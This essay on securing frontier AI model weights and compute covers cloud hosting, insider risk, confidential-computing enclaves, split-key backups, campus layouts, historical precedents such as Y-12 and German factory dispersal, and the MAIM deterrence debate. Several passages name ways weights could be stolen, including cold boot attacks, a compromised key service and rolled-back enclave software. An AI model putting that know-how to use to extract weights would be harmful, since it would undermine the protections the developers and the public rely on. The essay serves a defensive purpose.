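Anthropic publishes more about where its models run than about where it keeps their weights. By default, a request to one of its recent models may run in any available part of the world, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*. Customers can restrict a request to the United States for a 10% surcharge. Anthropic currently stores customers' data only in the United States, but it need not keep the weights in the same place. In *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, Anthropic advertises regional inference and availability on all major cloud platforms. Since running a model in a region requires its weights there, this implies that copies of Claude's weights exist in several regions and on several companies' hardware.

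When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 security standard, it listed more than 100 controls to protect model weights, mainly from sophisticated non-state attackers. One control requires two people to authorise access to the weights.

Habryka argued on the forum LessWrong that these protections can be no better than the security of the companies that own the computers. Because Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions, he inferred that its weights were in a large number of their data centres. He expected the same of Microsoft, which had just announced that it would host Claude. He thought a spying team backed by a senior executive at one of these companies could reach the machines and extract the weights. He considered an attempt unlikely, at about 6% within a year, and did not call Anthropic's choice reckless. He objected because Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate spies.

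Amazon's routing weakens the first step of his argument, because some regions that offer a model may not hold a copy of it. For example, a request for Claude Sonnet 4.5 made in Northern Virginia may run in Ohio, according to AWS. But the point about the hosts still applies even if far fewer regions hold copies.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to everywhere it deploys models, including the clouds, but declined to discuss particular partners. Another commenter defended Amazon's hardware, saying that it gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data and that an outside firm, NCC Group, had found no gaps in those claims. Habryka answered that unlimited physical access defeats most such designs, though he offered this as a judgement without demonstrating it. Amazon's critics and defenders agree, however, that protecting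 a copy at someone else's site depends on the hardware.

The exchange also showed that it can be unclear who counts as an insider. Anthropic's security policy at the time excluded attacks by insiders with access to systems that process weights. Habryka estimated that if this exclusion included the hosts' employees, it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that readers of the policy had expected. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access. A developer that serves its models from other companies' sites should therefore ask each host how many people could reach the machines, with or without permission.

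### Serving from fewer sites or sending out weaker models

One remedy is to serve the best model only from a few hardened sites. Distance from users is a small problem for chat, but laws on where data may go are harder to get around. As a compromise, a developer could follow Amazon's wider areas and run one hardened site each in the United States, the EU, Japan and Australia. This could satisfy customers who must keep data within those areas, but not customers who must keep it in a single EU country. With the earlier 2% yearly risk of theft at each site, the yearly risk of at least one theft is 7.8% for four sites and 41% for 26.

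The drawback is limited capacity, because four sites must absorb every surge in demand and a developer can no longer use whatever chips a cloud company has free elsewhere. AWS describes worldwide routing as the cheapest option with the highest throughput. Anthropic charges 10% more for staying in the United States, which gives a rough idea of how much a restriction might cost. However, the surcharge may not match the actual added cost, and hardened sites would cost more than ordinary ones.

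Another remedy is to keep the best model at a few hardened sites and send weaker models to the outer ones, which could answer routine questions and pass hard ones on. The outer sites would then handle a smaller share of the computing than of the requests. If 80% of requests go to a small model and the other 20% need a model that uses five times as much computing per answer, the best model still uses 56% of the computing, so the developer would need hardened sites for more than half of its serving capacity.

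Theft of a small model would also do some damage. It might reveal training methods, and today's second-best model may have been the best a year ago. Rivals' progress is the best guide for a developer deciding when an old model no longer needs strong protection. Once a freely available model is as capable, a thief gains little from the old weights except clues to how the developer made them.

### Running the weights inside protected memory

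A third remedy lets the best model run at ordinary sites but hides the weights from whoever controls the machines. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains why encryption alone cannot do this. To answer a question, the chip multiplies numbers from the question by the weights, so it needs the weights unencrypted. Methods of computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical for models this large.

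The design therefore decrypts the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operating system cannot read. It works in four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the file on ordinary drives. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The protected area starts a fixed program. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement that contains it.
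3. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it sends the key in a form that only this protected area can open.
4. The program decrypts the weights, answers requests and sends out only the answers.

If everything works, the protection holds even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine and the network around it. It guards against the people a developer worries about when it rents space from someone else: the host's administrators, a neighbouring tenant who breaks out of their own system, and a thief who copies the stored file.

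Physical attacks can still work, including cold boot attacks, which read what is left in memory after a restart. Leaked signals can reveal secrets, and a bug in the fixed program might let an attacker run code inside the protected area. In one version of the design, data passes unencrypted between the main processor and the AI chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not analyze the links between AI chips, though a frontier model usually runs on many chips at once. Insecure backups would also defeat the protection. The design also cannot keep a site running after a strike.

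The key service is a good target because it can unlock every copy. If the developer uses the cloud company's key service, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can change one setting and decrypt the weights. If the developer runs the service on its own machines, it has to build the service well and protect the connection to every site. The strictest option keeps the key service inside the protected area, so the key never leaves that area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's top two security levels as requiring this.

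Updates create another risk. When a developer finds a flaw in the fixed program, it must withdraw the old version's permission to get the key, or an attacker can load that version and use the flaw to reach the weights. A developer with ten hosts must ensure that none of them can still run the old version. It must also protect the computer that builds the program, since malicious code added there would reach all ten.

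Protected memory therefore lowers the risk at each site but adds points of failure that all the sites share, such as the key service. If it removes three quarters of the 2% yearly risk at each site, leaving 0.5%, ten sites would have a 4.9% yearly risk of theft plus whatever risk the key service adds, compared with 18% without protected memory. That would be a large gain for a developer that must serve from many places, but a model that needs SL5 would still be safer at a few sites, or in buildings like those in RAND's inference design.

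### Reserve copies with a split key

A reserve copy is an encrypted file of the weights that the developer keeps offline and away from its working sites. Nobody runs the model from it, so it can be stored in a safe rather than a data hall. Deciding who holds the key is the hard part, and Shamir's method of splitting the key solves much of this problem. The developer gives pieces to n holders and chooses a threshold k. Any k holders can rebuild the key together, while fewer than k learn nothing about it.

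For a threshold of three, the key is the height of a parabola at x = 0. If the key is 7, the developer picks a random parabola with that height at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The developer gives the five holders the heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Only one parabola passes through any three of these points, so any three holders can work out the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders cannot work out the key, because every possible key fits some parabola through their two points. The real method uses a very long key and does its sums with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two pieces give no hint of the key.

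With a 3-of-5 split, the developer loses the key only if three holders lose their pieces, and a thief must corrupt three holders to steal it. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that each holder independently has a 3% yearly chance of losing a piece and a 2% chance of giving it to a thief.

| Holders needed | Losses that destroy the key | Holders a thief must corrupt | Yearly chance of losing the key | Yearly chance of theft |
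|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 41 million | 9.6% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.026% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 14% | 1 in 310 million |

If two holders lose their pieces, recovery needs all three of the others, so any one of them can block it by refusing. If four holders turn up and one hands in a false piece, the developer can try each group of three until the file opens.

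The percentages are tiny only if the holders are independent. Five executives who work in one building could all lose their pieces in one fire. A government could compel every holder in its territory to give up their piece, so the developer might place the holders in several countries, with no more than two in any one. When a holder leaves, the developer should encrypt the file with a new key, hand out new pieces and destroy the old encrypted copy.

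A thief needs the encrypted file as well as the key, but the developer should still protect the file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could steal an encrypted model now and wait for a way to break the encryption. The weights are also exposed when the holders rebuild the key, so they should do this in a shielded room on a machine with no network connection.

A developer that follows the strictest hardware design needs a reserve copy more than others do. Some protected areas have no permanent storage, so a key service inside one has to keep its keys in memory, where a long power cut could destroy the only key. The reserve copy must therefore have a different key that people can hold, which makes it an exception to the rule that nobody can read the weights. This exception is tolerable because the key is split 3-of-5.

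During training, the developer has to refresh the reserve copy. Each version couriers leave at the store is another file to guard, so the developer should destroy old versions after testing the new one.

A reserve copy preserves the model but not the computing capacity to run it. Like Amazon's Gulf customers, the developer needs working machines elsewhere to restore it.

### One developer, three layouts

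Consider a developer with 1,000 megawatts of chips that keeps its newest model at every campus it has. It could choose one of three layouts:

- One campus holds all the chips and every copy of the weights.
- Two campuses on separate grids have 700 and 300 megawatts, and the developer keeps an offline reserve copy in a third place with a 3-of-5 key.
- Ten campuses have 100 megawatts each. Four of them share a grid, and there is no offline copy.

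The table shows what the developer loses in each case. The strike destroys the largest campus. The blackout hits the grid that powers the most chips, and it lasts longer than the generators' fuel.

| Event | One campus | Two campuses and a reserve copy | Ten campuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on one campus | All computing and the model | 70% of computing | 10% of computing |
| Regional blackout | All computing until power returns | 70% until power returns | 40% until power returns |
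| An insider steals a copy | Control of the newest model | Control of the newest model | Control of the newest model |
| An administrator deletes every online copy | The model | Time, until three holders restore it | The model |

An insider who steals one copy of the model does as much harm in any layout, but the number of people with the chance to steal it differs. On the earlier assumption that each campus needs 50 people in the halls whatever its size, and a gigawatt of chips needs another 500, one campus has 550 such people, two have 600 and ten have 1,000. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the model in a given year, the yearly risk of theft is 5.4%, 5.8% and 9.5% respectively.

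The last row shows why ten working copies don't replace a backup. If one administrator's account reaches every campus, one person can erase all ten copies, but not the offline one. With a few drives and five trustworthy people, the single campus could remove the same weakness and keep the model after a strike, though it would still have no computing.

If a strike destroyed the larger of the two campuses, the developer would lose most of its capacity, but the 300-megawatt campus could keep running the newest model for staff and some customers while the developer looked for chips to resume training. Training would continue if the strike hit the smaller campus instead. If the enemy hit both campuses within a week, the developer would have only the reserve copy, whereas the developer with ten campuses would still have 80% of its computing after two strikes.

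Even when nothing goes wrong, a developer with ten campuses can't train on more than 100 megawatts at once unless it links them with fast connections, which brings back the risks of joint training. A developer that wants the largest possible model would therefore reject this layout, however well it survives strikes.

A better layout combines the last two by treating work on older models separately. Suppose the developer puts 500 megawatts at its main campus, 200 at a second and 50 at each of six small sites that serve only older models, and keeps the reserve copy. If the main campus were struck, the developer would lose 50% of its computing instead of 70%. The newest weights are still at only two campuses, which have fewer chips, so about 450 people work in their halls. The risk that one of them steals the newest model is 4.4%, lower than with everything on one campus. But customers of the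 newest model would depend on those two campuses, and the main campus could train on no more than 500 megawatts.

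## Earlier choices between guarding a few sites and using many

Governments have chosen between a few guarded sites and many scattered ones before. Germany scattered its aircraft factories during the Second World War. In 1979 the United States planned to hide nuclear missiles among thousands of shelters, and in the 2000s it set out to gather its bomb-grade uranium and plutonium at fewer sites. Official investigators examined all three choices and quantified much of their cost.

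### German aircraft factories under bombing

Because Germany feared bombing, it built its newer aircraft plants in open country, and the Air Ministry limited most buildings to about 75,000 square feet. A typical plant was therefore a group of buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. One bomb could not stop such a plant, but a fleet of bombers could still target the whole site.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) drew on inspections of the ruins and interviews with people who had run the German industry. It reports that the Air Ministry finished a study of wider dispersal in 1942, but industrialists thought dispersal costly and the high command disliked its defensive character. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when American bombers with fighter escorts were already reaching targets deep inside Germany. Officials planned to divide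 27 main plants into 729 small ones and had reached about 300 when the war ended.

The German air force still accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, according to the survey's 1945 summary, reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987). Dispersal explains only part of the increase. Much of it came from plans made months earlier, and the industry had at least twice the plant it needed, because most factories had been working a single shift.

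The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Germany lost production of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it built 53,000. It attributed about half of the loss to bomb damage and the other half to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. Dispersal therefore reduced output by roughly 9,000 aircraft, or an eighth of what Germany could have built. The investigators still thought the loss would probably have been as large or larger if the factories had stayed where they were. Both estimates depend on guesses about what an undisturbed industry would have produced.

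Much of the burden of dispersal was extra labour. The head of the industry's main committee estimated that scattered production needed 20% more workers to move parts, inspect them and keep work on schedule. Each new site also needed managers and its own set of jigs, the frames that hold parts in place during assembly, and toolmakers could not make jigs fast enough. Germany limited the disruption by ordering German and foreign workers to move with their machines, a power that an AI developer does not have over its engineers.

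Dispersal did hide the industry. Allied intelligence estimated that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the true figure. Messerschmitt's forest factories, which had green roofs under the treetops, were the most successful. The Allies never found the exact location of any forest factory. One of Messerschmitt's took two months to build and cost 700,000 Reichsmarks, while a smaller underground plant cost almost six times as much and was still unfinished after ten months.

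### Why the scattered factories stopped

The scattered factories depended on railways, which were easier for bombers to find. German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August 1944, 550,000 in a week of late December and 214,000 in a week of early March 1945. As rail traffic fell, factories that bombers could hardly hit ran out of engines and parts.

If an assembly plant needs parts from ten sites and each delivery has a 99% chance of arriving on time, all ten arrive on time on 90% of days. If attacks on the railway cut each delivery's chance to 90%, all ten arrive on time on only 35% of days. Having several sources for each part helps when a factory is lost. When bombers hit Focke-Wulf's only supplier of tail assemblies, for example, other companies' reserves filled the gap. But having several sources helps much less against attacks on a railway they all use.

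By the end of the war Germany was trying to concentrate production again, underground and in concrete bunkers with roofs 20 to 30 feet thick. These sites still depended on outside supplies. Daimler-Benz had moved engine parts into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg that took its electricity from the local network. In March 1945, bombers attacking a nearby railway bridge damaged the mine's power cables, water plant, road and railway, but did no serious harm inside. The managers concluded that working underground was hopeless unless a plant had at least its own power, water, forge and foundry.

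Data centres that train one model together depend on fibre links, much as Germany's scattered factories depended on railways. Cutting the links would stop the training run even if every campus survived. Campuses that work separately would avoid this dependence, which was the main cause of the German failure. But unlike the German factories, a large campus cannot be hidden under trees, and a developer short of chips cannot increase output by adding a second shift.

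### The oil plants that could not disperse

Germany's synthetic oil industry, the only source of its aviation petrol, stayed concentrated because its plants were too large and complex to break up easily. The same air forces began attacking the plants in May 1944, and total output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 tons in September.

Leuna, Germany's largest synthetic oil plant in the Second World War, had a smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. Bombers attacked it 22 times in a year. Repair crews restarted it repeatedly, once within three days, but its output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The attackers had to fly 6,552 bomber sorties against the plant, but its defences did not keep it running.

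Leuna suffered so badly partly because the bombers kept returning. The ball-bearing industry was also concentrated, with about half its output near Schweinfurt, and two raids in 1943 severely damaged the plants there. But the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in the second raid and stayed away for four months. Germany used the time to disperse the industry, draw on stocks and redesign equipment to use other bearings. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found no sign that the raids had measurably affected essential war production.

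A campus built for one very large training run is more like Leuna than an aircraft factory, because its owner cannot divide the work without losing most of its value. Its air defence would have to do better than Leuna's, or there would have to be time to recover between attacks, as there was at Schweinfurt. Recovery might also be harder, because AI chips are probably more like the electrical controls of wartime machine tools than the tools themselves. Heavy tools often survived under the rubble and were used again, while fire destroyed their motors and controls.

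### Two hundred missiles among 4,600 shelters

American planners also feared that an attack would destroy their missiles when they considered where to put the MX, a new land-based nuclear missile. Existing missiles stood in hardened underground silos whose positions the Soviet Union knew. Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy the silos, and adding more concrete was expected to give less protection each year.

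In 1979 President Carter chose to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have its own 23 shelters, about a mile apart, and a truck would move the missile and 22 decoys among them. An enemy that could not tell missiles from decoys would have to attack every shelter.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by Congress's technical advisers, worked out how many shelters this would take. It wanted 100 missiles to survive, which means that 2,300 shelters must survive on average, since one in 23 holds a missile. It also assumed that each warhead had an 85% chance of destroying its shelter. As long as the enemy sends no more than one warhead to each shelter,

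shelters needed = 2,300 + 0.85 × warheads

| Soviet warheads aimed at the shelters | Shelters needed | Missiles | Cost to build, in 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 4,600 (Carter's plan) | 200 | $37 billion |
| 7,000 (possible by 1990) | 8,250 | 360 | $53 billion |
| 12,000 (possible by 1995) | 12,500 | 550 | $71 billion |

The larger numbers are based on the assumption that the Soviet Union kept adding warheads as fast as it had in the 1970s. Carter's plan would have failed against that many warheads. If 7,000 warheads struck 4,600 shelters, each shelter would receive one or two, and only about 17 of the 200 missiles would survive. Because construction would have taken years, the United States would also have had to choose the number of shelters before it knew how many warheads they would face.

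The plan depended even more on keeping the missiles' positions secret. An attack with 200 warheads would destroy about seven missiles if their positions were hidden, but about 170 if the enemy knew which shelters were occupied. A decoy would have to match a missile in every way a sensor could detect, including the amount of metal inside it. The Office of Technology Assessment regarded this as the equivalent of a new technology and expected doubts to remain even after successful tests.

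Secrecy would also have made active defence more efficient. A small anti-missile unit, hidden in the same way, would probably have shot down the first warhead aimed at each real missile. The enemy would not have known which shelters had this protection, so it would have had to send two warheads to every shelter. Against the 1990 threat, this defence would have cost $10 billion to $15 billion, compared with $15 billion to $20 billion for more shelters and missiles.

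The United States never built the shelters, because President Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981. The Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles in existing silos, even though the vulnerability of silos had prompted the search for alternatives. The study had also found that basing the missiles on small submarines was practical. The submarines would have cost about as much as Carter's plan, and a larger Soviet arsenal would not have raised their cost, but the first were unlikely to be ready before 1990.

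This kind of concealment would work poorly for chips. The scheme worked in theory because an empty shelter was cheap and looked the same as a full one. A decoy data centre would need outdoor cooling equipment and would have to give off as much heat as a real one, which would be very expensive.

Hiding which campus holds the newest weights is more plausible. If one of five campuses holds them and a thief attacks one at random, the earlier 2% risk falls to 0.4%. But the other four would need equally strong guards, or the difference would reveal where the weights are, so the developer would save nothing on protection. Staff would also know from the start which campus holds the weights, and a thief who breaks into the wrong one learns something and can try another, unlike a warhead, which is used up when it hits an empty shelter.

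### Bringing uranium and plutonium to fewer sites

The main fear about plutonium and highly enriched uranium was that terrorists would reach the material. In 2007 the Department of Energy kept large quantities at ten sites in eight states and planned to reduce the number of sites to five, according to *Securing U.S. Nuclear Material* (2007), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO. Each site needed protection against theft, sabotage that would scatter radioactive material, and intruders who might build a crude bomb on the spot.

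Cost, as well as fear, was a reason to consolidate the material. The department expected to spend $464 million to store and secure material at one laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, between 2007 and 2014, and more than $800 million to keep plutonium at its Hanford site until 2018. GAO had reported in 2005 that the department recognised that bringing its plutonium together could save money and improve security.

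Progress was slow despite agreement on the aim. After nearly two years, a committee had drafted two of eight plans, and consolidation across the whole system of sites had not begun. GAO blamed changes of leadership, poor initial data on how much each site held, and confusion about who could approve a plan. The department accepted GAO's recommendations but said GAO had given it too little credit for its progress.

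Some of the delay arose because workers must stabilise and package plutonium before moving it, and another site must have room for it. A developer can erase the weights at a campus in minutes, though it would still have to look for forgotten copies. The government also planned to reduce the amount of material it had to guard. It no longer needed about 375 tonnes of its highly enriched uranium for weapons, and it could dilute such material to make reactor fuel. For a developer, the closest equivalent is deleting old versions of a model.

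### Three intruders at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, was one of the five sites the department meant to keep. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012, five times the estimate given earlier for staffing forty guard posts at an AI campus. Before dawn on 28 July that year, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists cut through three fences, reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on its wall with a hammer, according to Liang's *Security Snafu* (2012).

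The alarms worked, but the guards responded to them poorly. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), a fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months. An officer looking through another camera missed the intruders although they were in view. A second officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive noticed the three intruders only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

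Several causes predated that night. One contractor ran the cameras and alarms and another employed the guards, so only the government was responsible for the whole system. Managers had left out a barrier that other parts of the site had, for budget reasons according to some officials, and the guard contractor had ended nightly patrols inside the protected area. A senior official thought that frequent false alarms might have made the guards complacent. Government supervisors saw good ratings, but those ratings drew on the contractors' self-assessments.

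Inspectors then came to test the guards. The day before a written test, one inspector found a copy of it in the patrol vehicle of the guard company official escorting him. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported the discovery, and its *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the answers had also leaked.

The intruders at Y-12 never got into the building, and nobody knows whether a serious attacker would have. But RAND would class these three as amateurs, and they got much closer than they should have at a site that spent $150 million a year on security. The earlier calculation assumed that a developer that spends 49 units on one site gets 49 units of defence, but some of the money at Y-12 went to a camera that did not work.

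Y-12 weakens the claim that concentrating money and guards in one place reliably produces a strong defence, though it does not show that ten sites would have been safer than five, since the same department would have supervised all ten. Consolidation reduces the risk of theft most when the owner closes its weakest sites, and Y-12 shows that these can be hard to identify. The department had rated Y-12 among the best, yet the site let repairs to critical equipment wait, while other nuclear sites apparently made them within a day. An owner that relies on such ratings might move its material to the wrong place.

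AI developers could easily split security between contractors in the same way. When a developer rents a campus, the landlord may employ the guards, another company may maintain the cameras, and the developer's own staff may watch the network. Unannounced tests by outsiders would probably reveal more about security at such a campus than reports from the companies that run it.

### Assets that can be copied and assets that cannot

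The German factories and the MX missiles are precedents for protecting chips, because their owners feared losing them and could not copy them. Uranium is the most similar of the three to model weights, though the comparison is imperfect.

| | Chips and factories | Missiles | Uranium and plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the owner copy it cheaply? | No | No | No | Yes |
| What the owner loses if one site is destroyed | That site's share | The missiles there | The material there | Nothing, if another copy exists |
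| What a thief gets from one site | At most that site's share | At most the missiles there | At most the material there | The whole model |
| Does theft leave something missing? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Because uranium cannot be copied, spreading it thinly can make theft harder. Suppose an owner has 100 units and a thief needs 25 to make a bomb. If all 100 are at one site with a 2% yearly risk of a break-in, the owner has a 2% yearly risk of losing enough for a bomb. If the owner puts 10 units at each of ten independent sites with the same break-in risk, a thief must rob three of them, and the yearly risk falls to about 0.09%. If each of those sites instead holds a full copy of a model, the yearly risk of losing the model is about 18%, because a thief needs to rob only one. Splitting the key to a stored copy, as in Shamir's method, gives model weights some of the same advantage as uranium.

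The American government could not rely on spreading its uranium thinly, because each of its ten sites held enough for a weapon. One successful robbery was enough, which made the problem nearly the same as protecting working copies of a model. If each site has a 2% yearly risk, going from ten sites to five lowers the total yearly risk from 18% to 9.6%, just as it would for weights. This is the best historical support for keeping the newest weights at few sites.

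A thief with stolen uranium, however, can make only as many bombs as the material allows, and an inventory should show that some is gone. Neither safeguard applies to weights, which can be copied repeatedly while the originals stay in place. The case for using few sites is therefore stronger for weights than it was for uranium, and a developer with a reserve copy also has less to fear from the destruction of any one site.

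Each of the three governments could plan mainly for one danger, but a developer whose chips run its newest model faces both in the same building. The nuclear sites are the closer precedent for a campus that holds the newest weights, and Y-12 shows how such a site can fail. The German aircraft industry, which kept producing until the links between its plants failed, is the better guide for a campus that runs only older models and small experiments.

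## How the layout of compute changes what rivals do

A rival can watch a country build its data centre campuses and respond long before any war. It may see a single campus as a chance to stop the whole programme with one raid, or new bunkers as a sign of plans it should prevent. Governments would have most reason to think this way if they believed the leader in AI could dominate everyone else.

### Deterrence by sabotage

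In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that states could deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. A state that tried could expect rivals to wreck its project before it succeeded, by anything from quiet interference with a training run to missiles. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each side could answer a nuclear attack in kind.

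Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defended the argument against its critics. It has five steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower its rivals and might even cancel out their nuclear weapons.
2. Rivals will notice a dash for it in time to act.
3. They can stop it, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most developers is lax, and the supply of the best chips is fragile.
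4. They will be willing to stop it, because no state can trust a rival's promise to use such a system peacefully.
5. A state that expects all this will slow down or negotiate.

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors.

The table shows how layout might affect each step. Its judgements go beyond what Hendrycks and Khoja wrote, and the last column assumes that every site holds the newest weights.

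| Step | Few sites | Heavy hardening | Many sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole control brings dominance | Weights are harder to steal, so a lead lasts longer | The same | Rivals may steal a copy and catch up |
| Rivals notice in time | Satellites can watch the site, though not the work inside | Spies find it harder to get in | Spies have more places to watch |
| Rivals can stop it | One raid may be enough | Only heavier weapons work | They must hit every site, unless the work needs all of them |
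| Rivals are willing | A small attack carries less risk of a wider war | Missiles may be the only option left | A large attack carries more risk |
| The threatened state holds back | It could lose everything | It fears an attack less | It fears an attack less |

A developer that makes its weights very hard to steal takes away a rival's least violent way of keeping up. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and so stay competitive. A reader who defended MAIM replied that stealing weights is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Weights still need guarding because criminals want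 them too, but advocates of good security seldom consider this drawback.

### Whether a threatened state would stop

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, objected that a state gains little by giving in to a threat of attack, because halting its programme would set it back roughly as much as the attack would.

A small calculation shows when this objection holds. Let G be the value to a state of finishing the project, D the value of the chips and buildings an attack would destroy, and s the chance that an attack succeeds. If stopping is worth zero, the state expects (1 − s)G − sD from carrying on, so the threat deters it only if

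s > G / (G + D)

When D is zero, only an attack that is certain to succeed would deter. If G is 100 and D is 25, the attack must have more than an 80% chance of success.

Suppose the rival has a 90% chance of destroying any campus it attacks. A state with one campus expects to lose 12.5 by carrying on, so it stops. If it has five campuses, any one of which could finish the work, the chance of losing all five is only 59%. It expects to lose chips worth 22.5 but has a 41% chance of a prize worth 100, so it carries on. But a project that needs all five campuses at once is almost certain to fail, because the rival has to destroy only one.

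Dispersal weakens deterrence only for work that can continue at the surviving sites. Automated research, in which thousands of AI agents run experiments, could continue wherever a copy of the newest model survived. So dispersal may give the most protection to the recursive AI research that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter, at least until that research needs another large training run.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even if it does not stop the project. The threatened state has to spend money on hardening instead of research, and it may avoid the methods its rivals have said they would attack.

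### Compute that is spread out or buried

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work for long. A state could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it across many sites or put it underground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make big data centres unnecessary to advance beyond the current frontier.

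Hendrycks and Khoja's answer concerns the near term, where the evidence mostly supports them. The largest campuses are still growing quickly, their cooling equipment has to stay outdoors, and rebuilding takes months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja add that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take time a developer needs to stay competitive.

The longer-term objection is more serious. If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a job that takes a gigawatt today would take 125 megawatts in two years and 16 megawatts in four. A country could hide a site that small. The trend may not last, and by then the leaders would be using their gigawatts for more advanced work. But if superintelligence takes a fixed amount of computing, rather than whatever the leader has, rivals will eventually be unable to see and strike the necessary sites.

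In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible. A country's whole AI industry may include hundreds of targets, but far fewer campuses can train the newest model. The number a rival would have to hit depends on where developers do that training, and at present they could choose to concentrate it at very few sites.

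An attack might also bring retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Russia and Ukraine have struck each other's data centres, but they were already at war, so those strikes are weak evidence of whether a state at peace would start a war this way.

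### A 2026 model of data centres as targets

A rival could also attack what the campuses depend on. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how two countries might compete in this way. The model tracks the chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers that a country needs for AI. These take different amounts of time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may still be held back by a shortage of electricity. Each country tries to relieve its own shortages and to worsen the other's through drone or missile strikes, cyberattacks, economic pressure or diplomacy.

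The model is a set of diagrams with arrows showing which quantities raise or lower others. Clancy and Naugle have not yet built a simulation, so their growth curves are hypotheses, and they call the work preliminary. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that some values are assumptions, including a 10% gap between the theoretical and actual computing output of chips.

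Clancy and Naugle also assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that states will compete over it. Their conclusion that data centres become strategic targets follows largely from that assumption, so the Gulf strikes are better evidence for the conclusion than their model is.

The model also cannot show whether concentration or dispersal is safer, because it measures a country's AI power mainly by its total computing, so a gigawatt counts the same at one campus as split across five. But its list of resources helps show what dispersal protects. Campuses on different grids and rivers share fewer risks to their electricity and water, yet they all need chips from the same few suppliers. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block that supply for months or years. Existing campuses would keep running during a blockade, but a country could not re-equip one it had lost.

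### Hardening as a provocation

Supporters and critics of MAIM disagree most directly about hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They say a state that hardened its project while rejecting negotiations and demands for transparency would give its rivals ample confirmation of its hostile intentions.

The most dangerous time may be while a state is still fortifying or dispersing its compute. If a strike has an 80% chance of success today but would have only a 20% chance in two years, once bunkers and air defences are ready, a rival that expects to need a strike eventually has a reason to launch it now. Dispersal creates the same incentive, but the change is harder to notice because each new data centre looks like ordinary business.

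Mazarr thinks protecting AI infrastructure would calm the rivalry. He lists hiding, dispersing and defending it among the ways to ensure that nobody can launch a successful first strike on it. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by making the threat of a first strike permanent. He also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict, along with the means to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

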